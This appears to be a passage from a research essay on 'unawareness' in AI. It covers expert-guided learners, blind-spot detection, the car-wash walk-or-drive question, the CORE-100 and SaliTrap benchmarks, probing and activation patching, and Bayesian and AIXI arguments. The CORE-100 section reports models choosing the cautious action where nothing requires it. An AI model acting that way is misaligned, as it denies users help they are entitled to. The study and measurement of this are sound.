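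*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) extended the method to tasks with several steps. The smaller task, in which a robot fetches coffee and may need an umbrella, has 6 variables and 4 actions, which make 256 combinations of state and action. The larger task, a factory that shapes, paints and joins parts, has 774,144 combinations. The factory learner started with 1 of 14 variables and 4 of 14 actions, and its initial model included only one goal, connecting the parts. In both tasks the learner converged on optimal behaviour, and it did so faster if it kept what it had learned before each discovery.

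Innes and Lascarides also prove that the learner's long-run loss falls to the level the expert tolerates, provided every missing variable matters to the best policy. In the coffee task, a tolerant expert never mentioned that the robot could fetch an umbrella, because the robot was already doing well enough without it. The learner's discoveries therefore depend on which mistakes the expert thinks are worth correcting.

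### Finding blind spots

A learner trained in a simulator can lack a variable because the simulator's designers left it out. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a self-driving car whose simulator contained no ambulances. On a real road, the car cannot tell a state with an ambulance from one without, so it drives on confidently when it should pull over. More training in the same simulator would not correct this error.

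Here, a *blind spot* is a simulator state where the learner chooses an action that would be unacceptable in at least one of the real states that look the same to the learner. A state may therefore be a blind spot even after a hundred safe outcomes, and one unacceptable outcome is enough to prove that it is.

The learner gets its evidence from an *oracle*, a person or better-equipped system that can see the real states. The oracle can correct the learner while it acts, or demonstrate the task while the learner compares the oracle's actions with its own. Demonstrations are harder to interpret, because an action that differs from the oracle's may still be acceptable. A statistical procedure estimates how unreliable the labels from this feedback are and combines them into a single label for each state the learner has seen. A classifier then predicts which other states are likely to be blind spots.

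The researchers tested the method on two simple games with a hidden feature. In Catcher, the player catches falling fruit but cannot tell good fruit from bad. The researchers scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of flagged states that are blind spots with the share of blind spots that the method flags. A perfect score is 1. When the oracle judged randomly chosen states and accepted only the best action, the score on unseen states was about 0.99, but people do not normally give feedback this way. With a more lenient oracle and feedback from actual play, the score on unseen states was 0.52 for corrections and 0.15 to 0.27 for demonstrations. A skilled demonstrator avoids bad fruit, so the learner gets no data on what happens near it.

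The second game was a version of Flappy Bird in which the learner could not see what the pipes were made of. The learner asked the oracle for help whenever the classifier predicted a blind spot. Under the lenient oracle, a learner that never asked scored −316 and one that always asked scored 13. After training on corrections, the learner scored −125 while asking 14% of the time. With one kind of demonstration feedback, it scored −373, worse than never asking, because that feedback marked dangerous starting states as safe.

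The learner finds out from the oracle where its description is unreliable, but not which variable is missing. A drug system trained this way might learn that pharmacists often overrule it on older patients with poor kidney function, and refer such patients to them, but it would still have no medicine field. The designer supplies the assumptions that blind spots exist and that they correlate with features the learner already observes, as ambulances might be recognisable by their size or colour. If spironolactone were equally common among all kinds of patients, the method would have no pattern to learn.

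*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) gives the task of finding blind spots to an outside observer who already knows all the relevant features and the best policy. The observer watches an actor, who need not suspect a blind spot, and considers every combination of features the actor might be unable to see, together with different rates of random error. The observer calculates how probable the actor's behaviour would be in each case, then uses Bayes' rule to infer how probable each case is.

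In one test, the actor, a program, was meant to collect green objects and avoid red ones but could not see colour. After 100 observations, the method gave a 70% probability to the correct answer, that colour was the only hidden feature. It estimated the rate of random error at 40%, when the true rate was 10%. Letting the error rate vary still improved the results, because the method would otherwise have attributed random errors to extra blind spots.

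In the other test, people memorised three recipes and prepared 25 dishes in a mock kitchen where nothing distinguished the salt from the sugar. About 24% of their actions were errors, and less than a third of those errors came from confusing salt and sugar. The method identified the exact pair of blind spots about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a random guess. But these people were aware of both ingredients and only lacked the information to tell them apart, so they were uncertain or mistaken rather than unaware. The method detects that a feature did not influence someone's actions, which could happen because they have no variable for it, don't use the variable, or lack information about its value.

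### From small worlds to large networks

In all these experiments, the researchers wrote down a complete problem and then hid part of it from the learner. They could therefore count what the learner was missing and measure how much worse it performed as a result. A large neural network develops its own internal representation during training, and there is no agreed list of states or variables to check it against.

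The impossibility result for unknown actions does not depend on how a learner stores its policy, so a larger network would help only if it raised the chance of discovery. Applying the theorem to a language model would require estimating the discovery function D, and the theory includes no method for doing so.

The argument about merged states also applies to networks if the missing information never reaches the input. When two patients have identical records, a network of any size must treat them alike, apart from any randomness in its output. But if the information is in the input, as when an ambulance appears in a camera image, a network that ignores it may do so only because nothing in training made it matter, and further training could change that.

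Averaging the values of known states is harder to carry over to neural networks. The method depends on detecting that a state has no entry in a table, but a neural network computes an output for any input of the right form, including unfamiliar ones. A designer would have to add a separate test for unfamiliar states.

In 2018, Innes and colleagues wrote that adjusting a neural network's weights to satisfy an expert's qualitative statement was an unsolved problem. A language model can now read the statement, which makes it much easier to introduce a new variable. But a language model can repeat a fact correctly and still not use it, whereas Innes and colleagues' learner recalculated its best action whenever it added a variable. Conflicting feedback is weaker evidence of a missing variable when it comes from people, because they make mistakes and disagree.

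Current robotics research also aims to build systems that extend themselves. *Learning to Live* (2026) describes a framework in which a robot develops new methods when it encounters a gap in its abilities, and keeps those that pass validation as new skills. This approach suits failures that the robot can detect, such as not finishing a task. The drug system without a medicine field finishes its task every time it approves the antibiotic, so it would not detect the gap until someone reported the harm.

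## What it means for a language model not to represent something

When a language model reads a prompt, each layer of its network computes a large set of numbers, called *activations*. None of these numbers carries a label such as "other medicines", so a researcher has no list of variables to check for a missing entry. The researcher needs a test to claim that the model does not represent something. There are three obvious tests, and each can give misleading results.

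### Three tests

One test is to train a simple classifier, or *probe*, to read the information from the model's activations. A researcher collects activations from many prompts, some about patients who take an interacting medicine and some about patients who do not, and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart. If it works on new prompts, the activations contain information that separates the groups. Other methods need no labelled examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one called the *logit lens*, which applies the network's final step, where activations are turned into words, to an earlier layer. This shows which words the model ranks highest partway through its computation.

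A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information. If a patient's record lists spironolactone, the activations will almost certainly contain some trace of the word, even if that trace has no effect on the model's advice. The probe may also be detecting a difference in wording between the two groups of prompts. A failed probe is not conclusive either, because the information may be present in a form the probe can't detect.

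Another test is to ask the model whether spironolactone and the antibiotic interact. If it correctly explains that they do, it either stores the fact or can work it out. But the question mentions both drugs, so the answer does not show that the model would have considered the interaction unprompted.

The remaining test changes the fact and checks whether the decision changes too. Suppose a model approves the antibiotic for a patient who takes spironolactone and for an otherwise identical patient who does not. Spironolactone then has no effect on the decision, which is what matters most to the patient. But the test does not show whether the model lacks the variable, fails to consider it, or gives it too little weight. A model can also pass for a bad reason, for example by refusing the antibiotic whenever a record lists more than three medicines.

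The table shows the results to expect if all three tests worked perfectly.

| Variable | Can a probe decode it? | Does the model state it when asked? | Does the decision follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | No | No, unless the question supplies it | No |
| Unused | Usually | Yes | No, or not enough |
| Governs the decision | Yes | Usually | Yes |

### The car-wash question

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away. He asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

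The question spread quickly. Wunderlich tested models on it for Opper, a company that provides access to AI models, and reported the results in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. On a single try, 11 of the 53 models chose driving. Over ten tries each, 5 chose driving every time, 15 sometimes and 33 never. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% chose driving.

Some models gave the right answer for the wrong reason. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In ten further tries, it made the same argument but recommended walking every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the user might need to drive the car into an automatic wash, but still recommended walking.

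A model can also reach the right answer from the distance alone. When the car wash was 8,500 metres away, 44 of the 46 models that voted in Opper's *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 8,500 meters* chose driving. Amazon's Nova Lite's explanation was that such a long walk would take too much time and effort. It did not mention that the car had to be at the car wash.

The same model can also reason differently from one try to the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose driving in four of its ten tries, correctly explaining that the car needed to be at the car wash, and chose walking in the other six. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a consideration can come up in one response and not in another, even when the prompt is identical. This makes it hard to treat a prompt as fixing the state in formal models of unawareness, which specify what an agent has in mind at each state.

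In a later poll, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car. The Car Wash Is 50 Meters*, 22 models still chose walking and 12 chose driving. Claude Opus 4.8 chose driving, for the right reason, in the one vote the poll records for it. Correct answers from newer models are harder to interpret, because their training data may include discussions of the question.

### Prompting the model to supply the fact

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, studied why Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the question wrong. Jo moved the car wash to 100 metres away and ran each version of the prompt 20 times. With no further instructions, the model never recommended driving. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself 95% of the time. Jo acknowledges that this follow-up nearly gives away the answer.

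A different prompt provides better evidence that the model already had what it needed to work out that the car must be at the car wash. It told the model to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result before giving advice. The prompt did not mention where the car was or needed to be, yet the model recommended driving in 17 of 20 runs. It had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17, and in terms of the person in the three failures. This version of the model dates from September 2025, before the question became famous, so it could not have memorised the answer from later discussion.

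Giving the model more facts helped much less. When the prompt included a description of the user's car and the fact that it was parked in the driveway, but not the four-part format, the model answered correctly in only 6 of 20 runs.

The four-part format worked much less well inside a long prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 runs with the short prompt. When the same instructions were part of a prompt of more than 60 lines for an interview-coaching product, it was right in none of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. In a separate trial with the coaching product, a reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four parts, stated that the car had to be driven there, and ended by recommending driving. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model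 to answer before it reasons. That would explain this reply, but the long prompt differed from the short one in many other ways, and Jo did not test those differences separately.

The format did not help a smaller model either. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), Qwen3-8B recommended walking in every run with the same short prompt. Across all the prompts, 95% of its definite recommendations were wrong, and letting it reason at length before answering barely helped.

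### Changing the distance

Whether a model mentions the car is a separate question from whether the need for the car affects its decision. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured the effect on decisions in seven open-weight models. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared trips to a car wash with trips to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close.

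The score is the logarithm of the probability of "walk" minus the logarithm of the probability of "drive". It is positive when "walk" is more probable and negative when "drive" is. A score of 4.9, for example, means "walk" is about 134 times as probable as "drive".

If the need for the car governed the decision, the score for the car wash would be negative at every distance. If that need had no effect, the car wash and the coffee shop should have roughly the same scores. The results fell between these two cases, as four of the seven models show.

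| Model | Score for coffee shop at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Shortest tested distance at which it favours driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m |

In every model, the score fell similarly with distance for both trips, and the car-wash curve was lower by a roughly constant amount. The curves were just as similar when a petrol station or a tyre shop replaced the car wash. GPT-OSS-120B gets the original question right, but only because its baseline preference for walking is weak. Its car-wash score still falls with distance, although distance should be irrelevant.

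So the purpose of the trip affects the decision, but a short distance can outweigh it. This does not show that the models represent the need to bring the car. Only the car-wash prompt mentions a car, and that word alone could make "drive" more probable.

### Removing the requirement

Li and colleagues then tested how widely the problem occurs. They wrote 500 prompts, including 142 in which an obvious cue, such as a short distance or a low price, conflicts with an unstated requirement. Fourteen models averaged 84.2% accuracy on these 142. The models did worst on *presence constraints*, where an object has to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question. They averaged 61.5% on these, compared with 81.7% to 93.3% on the other kinds, such as a shop that does not offer the service or a load too heavy to carry. On 19 scenarios written with three strengths of cue, accuracy rose from 70.0%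 with a strong cue to 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one.

A model that always favours the cautious option would score well on these prompts without considering the requirement. It would recommend driving to the car wash to get the car washed, but it would also recommend driving there to buy a gift card, which doesn't require the car. Many of the 500 prompts came with a version that removed the requirement, but these versions usually changed much of the wording too.

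CORE-100 is a set of 100 scenarios, each with two nearly identical versions. The hidden requirement applies in the *Active* version but not in the *Removed* version. In one pair, the Active version involves a couch and the Removed version a lamp, which is light enough to carry. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the best action for each version and that action differed between the two.

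They define *selectivity* as

S = p_A − p_R,

where p_A is how often the model chooses the cautious action when the requirement applies, and p_R is how often it chooses the same action when the requirement does not apply. A model that always responds correctly has S = 1 − 0 = 1. One that always chooses the cautious action has S = 1 − 1 = 0, although it gets every Active question right.

Ordinary accuracy on the Active questions is just p_A, and it misleads about both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4:

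| Model | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first of the ten models tested on accuracy, with a perfect score, but fourth on selectivity. In 19 of the 100 pairs, it usually chose the cautious action in both versions. GPT-5.4 has 92% accuracy, but it also takes the cautious action in 31% of the cases where nothing requires it. DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth on accuracy to second on selectivity.

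The human raters chose the cautious action 96.5% of the time in the Active versions and 9.8% in the Removed ones, for a selectivity of 0.867. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro had a higher selectivity, at 0.876. The human score is somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to choose which scenarios to keep.

A model that chooses the cautious action when nothing requires it is, if anything, applying a requirement too widely rather than showing unawareness. All ten models made this error more often than they missed a real requirement. They performed well on Active questions, with presence constraints the main exception. Their average p_A was 0.73 for presence constraints and at least 0.92 for every other kind. Only 47% of GPT-5.4's answers about presence constraints were correct, compared with all of its answers about the other kinds.

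In another version of each scenario, the researchers added a clause that stated the requirement, such as the couch being too heavy to carry. For comparison, they added an irrelevant clause of similar length, such as one about the colour of the couch's fabric. Stating the requirement raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points more than the irrelevant clause did, and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12 points. These models can often act on the requirement when the prompt states it. Part of their difficulty is that an unstated requirement either does not enter their reasoning or has too little effect on their answer.

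Prompts that ask a model to think more carefully barely improved selectivity. The researchers tested three such prompts, including one that asks for a list of the conditions needed to reach the goal, on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically reliable gain, of just 0.04. A fourth prompt asked the model to imagine that the most important resource or place was unavailable. It cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, because the model began applying requirements where there were none. Accuracy on the Active questions hardly changed, so an ordinary benchmark would not have shown the drop in selectivity.

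The same bias can affect an AI that grades the answers. When the researchers gave a grading model the hidden requirement from the Active version, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to Removed questions as wrong. Without that information, it graded all of them correctly.

### Looking for the requirement inside the model

In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) applied the decoding test to Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained probes to distinguish prompts with a hidden requirement from versions without it. On scenarios not used to train them, the best probes were 94.5% accurate for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% accurate for GPT-OSS-20B.

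To test whether this information could change the decision, they used *activation patching*. They first ran each model on a prompt that stated the requirement and saved its activations at the last word, in the layer where the probe worked best. They then ran the model on the original prompt and replaced the corresponding activations with the saved ones.

Patching saved activations into Qwen3-14B multiplied the odds of the correct answer by about 600. The patch had much less effect on prompts without the hidden requirement, so it was not just pushing the model towards the cautious answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, patching made almost no difference. Li and colleagues conclude that missing a hidden requirement is "a routing problem, not a knowledge problem", meaning that the information is in the network but does not reach the decision.

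The evidence for that conclusion is only suggestive. The scenarios came from the 500-prompt benchmark, where the versions with and without a requirement tend to differ in length and wording, so the probes may have partly detected those differences. Patching at a single point can also miss information that travels through the network another way. GPT-OSS-20B did answer better when the prompt stated the requirement, so the information could affect its decision through a route that the patch did not reproduce.

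Jo's study of Qwen3-8B shows how easily a decoding test can fail. Jo used an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and first checked the method on activations from the point where Qwen3-8B was writing its recommendation to walk. The oracle was right in only 2 of 16 cases when asked what answer the model was going to give, but in 11 of the same 16 when asked whether the model was going to say walk or drive. A researcher who had tried only the first question might have concluded that the activations did not contain the answer.

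With the better question, the oracle read "walk" just before the recommendation in 15 of 22 responses (68%), compared with 17% for unrelated prompts. It did so even in five of the six responses that went on to recommend driving. Jo calls these results preliminary because the samples are small. The results also concern which answer the model was leaning towards, not whether it represented the need for the car.

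### Noticing a problem and carrying on

In the car-wash question, a model can miss the requirement, or it can mention the requirement and still recommend walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a benchmark designed to separate these two failures. In its 1,145 items, users ask for help with things that can't work and give figures that invite a calculation. In one, a user asks how many trips a worker will need to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, and what the trips will cost. In another, a shopper plans to pay a supermarket with amusement park tokens and asks how much change to expect. A response counts as correct only if it identifies the problem and declines to produce the plan or figure.

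The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, did this on 54.8% of the items, and eight models stayed below 30%. These numbers do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that had already made a strong model fail, and made the problem harder to spot when a model noticed it too easily. The four models they used for this were among the 12 tested.

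The share of all responses that identified the problem early but complied anyway ranged from 13.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 44.0% for GLM-5.1. Wu and colleagues also report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after recognising a problem, but that figure excludes responses that recognised the problem and correctly declined. GLM-5.1 correctly declined on 27.1% of items, so it complied in 44.0 / (44.0 + 27.1), or about 62%, of the responses that identified the problem early. The same calculation gives about 20% for Claude Opus 4.7.

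Wu and colleagues retested the cases where four of the models had noticed the impossible premise but complied anyway. They did this in three ways: they hinted that the task might be impossible, told the model that the request contained an impossible premise, or dropped the request and asked only whether the premise was realistic. The table shows how often the model then identified the problem and declined to go along with it.

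| Second attempt | GLM-5.1 | Kimi-K2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 98.8% | 92.9% | 60.1% | 89.6% |
| Told of an impossible premise | 98.9% | 92.8% | 95.5% | 90.4% |
| Asked only about the premise | 96.5% | 90.1% | 94.1% | 91.3% |

Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the original request suppressed knowledge the models already had. That is plausible for these cases but not surprising, since the models had pointed out the problem in their first response. The experiment did not include responses that never mentioned a problem, where missing knowledge would be most likely to show up.

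A general instruction to check whether a task is possible also raised GLM-5.1's score on the full benchmark from 25.9% to 57.4%. But every SaliTrap request is impossible, so a model could improve simply by rejecting more requests. The CORE-100 results make this a serious possibility, and testing it would require a matched set of requests that can succeed.

### Unused or absent?

Most of the failures in these studies look more like failures to use a variable than failures to represent it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the missing fact when it had to state the task, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced it without help, and several models did better once the prompt stated the requirement. In many SaliTrap responses, the model stated the relevant fact and then ignored it. A fact described as unused may still have some effect. In the distance experiments, the purpose of the trip moved the decision in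 the right direction but did not determine it.

This is still an inference from behaviour. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues say that their claims are "behavioral" and do not describe how the models compute their answers. Wu and colleagues describe the failures as suppressed knowledge, but caution that their measurements alone do not establish a causal claim about what a model knows internally. A model that can explain why a car must be at a car wash may still not have represented that requirement while answering the original question.

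Jo connects the car-wash question to the *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Li and colleagues also mention it. The original problem is how a reasoning program can know what an action leaves unchanged, for example that walking to the car wash leaves the car at home. Jo also uses the term for the broader difficulty of telling which unstated facts are relevant. A system can have this difficulty even when it has every fact it needs, so calling the car-wash failure a frame problem does not imply that anything is missing from the model.

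A clearer example of an absent variable might be a concept that appeared only after a model's training ended, such as a newly discovered way for two drugs to interact. The concept would also have to be one that the model could not readily build from concepts it already has, because a model can be merely uncertain about something new, such as the effects of an unfamiliar drug.

If the model lacked the concept, asking it to state its task or list the relevant conditions should not lead it to mention the concept, although describing the concept in the prompt might. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, needed only to state the task. But a model that fails to respond to such prompts may still have the concept. The short prompt with the four-part format did not help Qwen3-8B, yet the model recommended driving in a few runs with other prompts.

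## The objection that unawareness is only a kind of uncertainty

A sceptic can agree that people and machines overlook things but doubt that unawareness is a separate kind of failure. On this view, an overlooked event is an uncertain event with a very low probability. The theorem that standard probability models cannot represent unawareness will not persuade the sceptic, who may prefer to keep the models and drop the concept.

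### A probability for every conceivable event

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for measurable uncertainty and "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. The economist Milton Friedman rejected the distinction. *Radical uncertainty*, an article from the European money and finance forum SUERF, quotes him as writing that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event".

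The argument for this view is that if a person's choices are consistent in certain ways, some set of probabilities fits them, even if the person never thinks in numbers. An observer can measure the probability a person gives an event by offering bets on it. Since the observer can offer a bet on any event, every event has a probability, and ignoring an event means betting as if its probability were near zero.

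The weak point of the claim is the word "conceivable". If it means conceivable to the person choosing, the claim doesn't cover events they have never thought of. If it means conceivable to the observer, the person's choices may not fit any probability. For example, no probability for the lawsuit could explain why the buyer who never thought of it was indifferent among three contracts.

*Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2013) turned this kind of example into a definition of unawareness. An event is *null* for a person if changing the payoffs in that event never affects the person's choices. Giving the lawsuit probability zero makes only "lawsuit" null, while being unaware of it makes both "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit" null. Schipper proved that, in finite models whose preferences meet certain conditions, this definition is equivalent to the one based on a lattice of state spaces.

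A defender of Friedman can still reply that one set of probabilities fits even the unaware buyer. In earlier work, Schipper showed how to construct it by pooling the states from every space in the lattice. For the drug system without a medicine field, all the probability goes to the two states that describe only kidneys. "Takes spironolactone" and "does not take spironolactone" both get zero probability because neither is true in those two states. So an outsider can treat the system as if it had probabilities for everything, but only by adding states in which a statement about spironolactone is neither true nor false. Standard models do not allow such states, so the unawareness remains in the structure of the model.

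Choice experiments of this kind are hard to run on people. A researcher might need the same person to choose while aware of only one event and later while aware of only another, but people cannot forget the first event on request. A language model can start each trial in a fresh conversation, although the wording of a bet may still make it aware of the event it is supposed to be unaware of.

Friedman may also have been arguing with a position that Knight did not hold. Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, argue that Knight was concerned with how people classify outcomes before they assign probabilities. A used-car buyer may not know whether a car is a lemon, but buyer and seller agree on what a lemon is. Under Knight's uncertainty, people lack such categories. In the chapter *Meaning of Risk and Uncertainty*, Knight wrote that businesses could turn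 losses into predictable costs "if only all the alternative possibilities are known," along with their probabilities.

On this reading, a manufacturer who considers expanding a factory estimates both what might happen and how likely that estimate is to be right. Knight accepted that the second estimate can be a probability, so Friedman's point does not affect the first. Unlike the drug system, a manufacturer who doubts his own list of outcomes already has some awareness of unawareness.

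In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) ask what basis a caveman would have for estimating the year someone will invent the graphics processor. They also quote the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who observe that anyone who could assign a probability to the invention of the wheel would already have invented it.

Ordinary probability can do better than these examples suggest if it drops the labels. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* defines events by which samples are of the same kind, without naming the kinds. Three samples can form five patterns, from all alike to all different. A person can therefore bet that the third sample will be of a new kind without being able to describe that kind. But the person must recognise a new kind on seeing it. The drug system would not, because it would record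 a patient on spironolactone as another patient of the same age with the same kidney function and allergies.

### A prior that contains every hypothesis

A more ambitious version of the objection uses a prior, or set of starting probabilities, that seems to include every possibility. Any computable way of predicting observations corresponds to a program for a universal computer. The *Solomonoff prior* gives each program *n* bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of producing it with random coin flips. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, uses this prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Some of the programs in this prior simulate patients who take spironolactone. AIXI never has to add a possibility, so all its ignorance would be uncertainty.

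Even in theory, including every program does not ensure that each gets a sensible weight, because the weights depend on the choice of universal computer. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) notes that changing the computer alters the length of the shortest program for any string by at most a fixed amount, but adding even 100 bits to a program divides its weight by about 10³⁰. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that some choices of computer make the prior "dogmatic", with nearly all its weight on one environment.

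A more basic problem is that no real agent can use the full prior. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses *realizability*, the assumption that the prior gives the true environment at least some probability. AIXI satisfies this assumption only if its environment is computable and AIXI is outside it. No computer can run AIXI, so a world that contains AIXI is not among AIXI's hypotheses. A real agent is part of its environment and smaller than it. To model that environment in every detail, it would have to contain a model of itself as large as itself.

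An agent much smaller than its environment may still have the true hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that an agent might know the exact laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, which could fit in a short program, but be unable to work out most of the consequences, a problem called *logical uncertainty*. This supports the sceptic's objection less than it seems to, because a Bayesian can test a hypothesis only by knowing what it predicts. An agent that cannot run the program therefore gains little from having it among its hypotheses.

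Bayesian learning still offers one useful guarantee when the true hypothesis is missing. Let π(h) be the starting probability of hypothesis *h*, and h(e) the probability that *h* gives to the evidence *e*. The agent's own probability for the evidence, M(e), is a weighted sum over all its hypotheses, so it is at least π(h) × h(e). Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ M(e) ≤ −log₂ h(e) + log₂(1/π(h)).

The left side is the agent's total prediction loss in bits, which grows when the agent gives low probability to what happens. If *h* is one of 1,024 hypotheses with equal starting weights, the agent's loss is at most 10 bits more than *h*'s, whether the agent predicts for ten patients or ten million. The proof does not require any of the hypotheses to be true.

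This guarantee compares the agent only with hypotheses on its list. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only whether it lands heads 60% or 40% of the time. Starting from even odds, the agent moves towards the 60% hypothesis with each head and towards the 40% hypothesis with each tail. It is 99.2% sure of the 60% hypothesis whenever heads lead by 12, and equally sure of the 40% hypothesis whenever tails lead by 12. With a fair coin, both will happen repeatedly, so more evidence never settles its opinion. The agent's total loss stays within one bit of the better hypothesis's, but each hypothesis loses about 0.03 bits per flip on average compared with the truth, so the agent's total gap from the truth grows without limit.

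Demski and Garrabrant list other things that can fail without realizability. Probabilities may be poorly calibrated, estimates of averages and hidden variables may be badly wrong, and the agent may misidentify what causes what. The existing proofs that AIXI acts well, as opposed to predicting well, all assume realizability. Researchers have tried to build a version of AIXI that is part of its own world, and *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports both positive and negative results for one of these attempts.

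The coin example also shows that a missing hypothesis is not always unawareness. The agent has heads and tails in mind throughout, and its prior omits only the coin's true bias. The realizability problem therefore refutes the claim that a real agent's prior leaves nothing out, but it does not by itself show that a particular omission is unawareness.

### A model that can express almost anything

A language model seems to be a practical substitute for the sceptic's universal prior. It assigns some probability to every possible sequence of words, and nearly any proposition can be written as such a sequence, including one about a drug or an invention nobody has thought of. If having a probability for a proposition is enough for awareness of it, the model is aware of almost every proposition.

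*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes a related argument in reply to Lehman and colleagues. It says a distribution over all sequences can represent unknown unknowns as rare events or as part of the *missing mass*, the probability left for things that have not yet appeared. The paper describes this as turning "unknown unknowns" into "unknown knowns", or implicit knowledge.

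But a language model's basic output is the probability that certain words come next, not the probability that a sentence is true. "The patient takes spironolactone" and a paraphrase can have very different probabilities as text, although they are true in the same cases. A machine that typed letters and spaces at random would also give every sentence a positive probability, but it would not have considered this patient's medicines.

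A language model is much better than a random typist, because it can explain what spironolactone does and reason about it. That ability shows that the model can consider the drug, but not that it did so when it approved the antibiotic. In the car-wash tests, some models that could state why the car had to be there still recommended walking.

The argument is stronger against the claim that a language model *lacks* a variable, because the phrase "implicit knowledge" describes an unused variable much better than an absent one. The sceptic has shown that one explanation of the failure is often wrong, but not that the failure is uncertainty.

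### Can broad training make up for the gap?

Lehman and colleagues argue that the trouble starts with how researchers define the learning problem. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the world after training will resemble the world during training. It often treats each attempt at a task as separate from the next, although a robot's motors wear with each attempt. It also usually discounts later rewards. With a discount of 1% per step, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its value.

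Researchers have relaxed these assumptions, but Lehman and colleagues think the fixes mostly leave the problem to the designer. In *meta-learning*, for example, a program trains on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. The researcher still chooses the range of tasks, and training doesn't reward the program for preparing for anything outside it. Optimising hard against the known risks can even make the unknown ones worse. An airliner that carries exactly enough fuel for its route does slightly better on a normal day but much worse when something unexpected happens.

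They contrast this "anticipate-and-train" approach with biological evolution, which they call "diversify-and-filter". Evolution produces many kinds of organism, each a bet on how to survive. Organisms create new problems for one another, and those that cannot cope die out. Every part of the design can change, and failures count no matter how late they occur. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels from Europe reached the North American Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and spread rapidly, although they had not evolved in those lakes.

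The mussels somewhat overstate evolution's robustness, since a species that died in the ballast tank would not have become famous. That robustness also depends on extinctions. Lehman and colleagues themselves mention the trilobites, which lasted more than 200 million years before dying out. A hospital could not develop a drug system by releasing many versions and keeping those whose patients survived.

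The comparison also shows that robustness does not require awareness. A mussel can survive in the Great Lakes without a model of them, and spare fuel helps an airliner even if nobody foresaw the delay. An unaware system can therefore be fairly safe if it has enough slack. Lehman and colleagues are mainly concerned with robustness, and their "Knightian uncertainty" covers both outcomes that people cannot assign a probability to and outcomes they cannot anticipate, so their argument does not by itself show that a given failure came from a missing variable.

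The rival view is that large models trained on very broad data will become robust anyway. A situation that surprises the designer may still resemble something in the training data, and a large network may generalise to it. Lehman and colleagues accept that this approach has worked remarkably well and call the failures of current models "a moving target". But they doubt it will be enough, partly because of the fragility of AI agents and the ARC puzzles, which test whether a system can pick up an unfamiliar skill.

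That evidence is much less convincing now. Lehman and colleagues already wrote in January 2025 that ARC had stumped language models only "until recently". They also worried that agents' small errors compound. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and models have largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025. Anyone who took the formalisms to imply that such progress was impossible was wrong, though Lehman and colleagues did not claim this.

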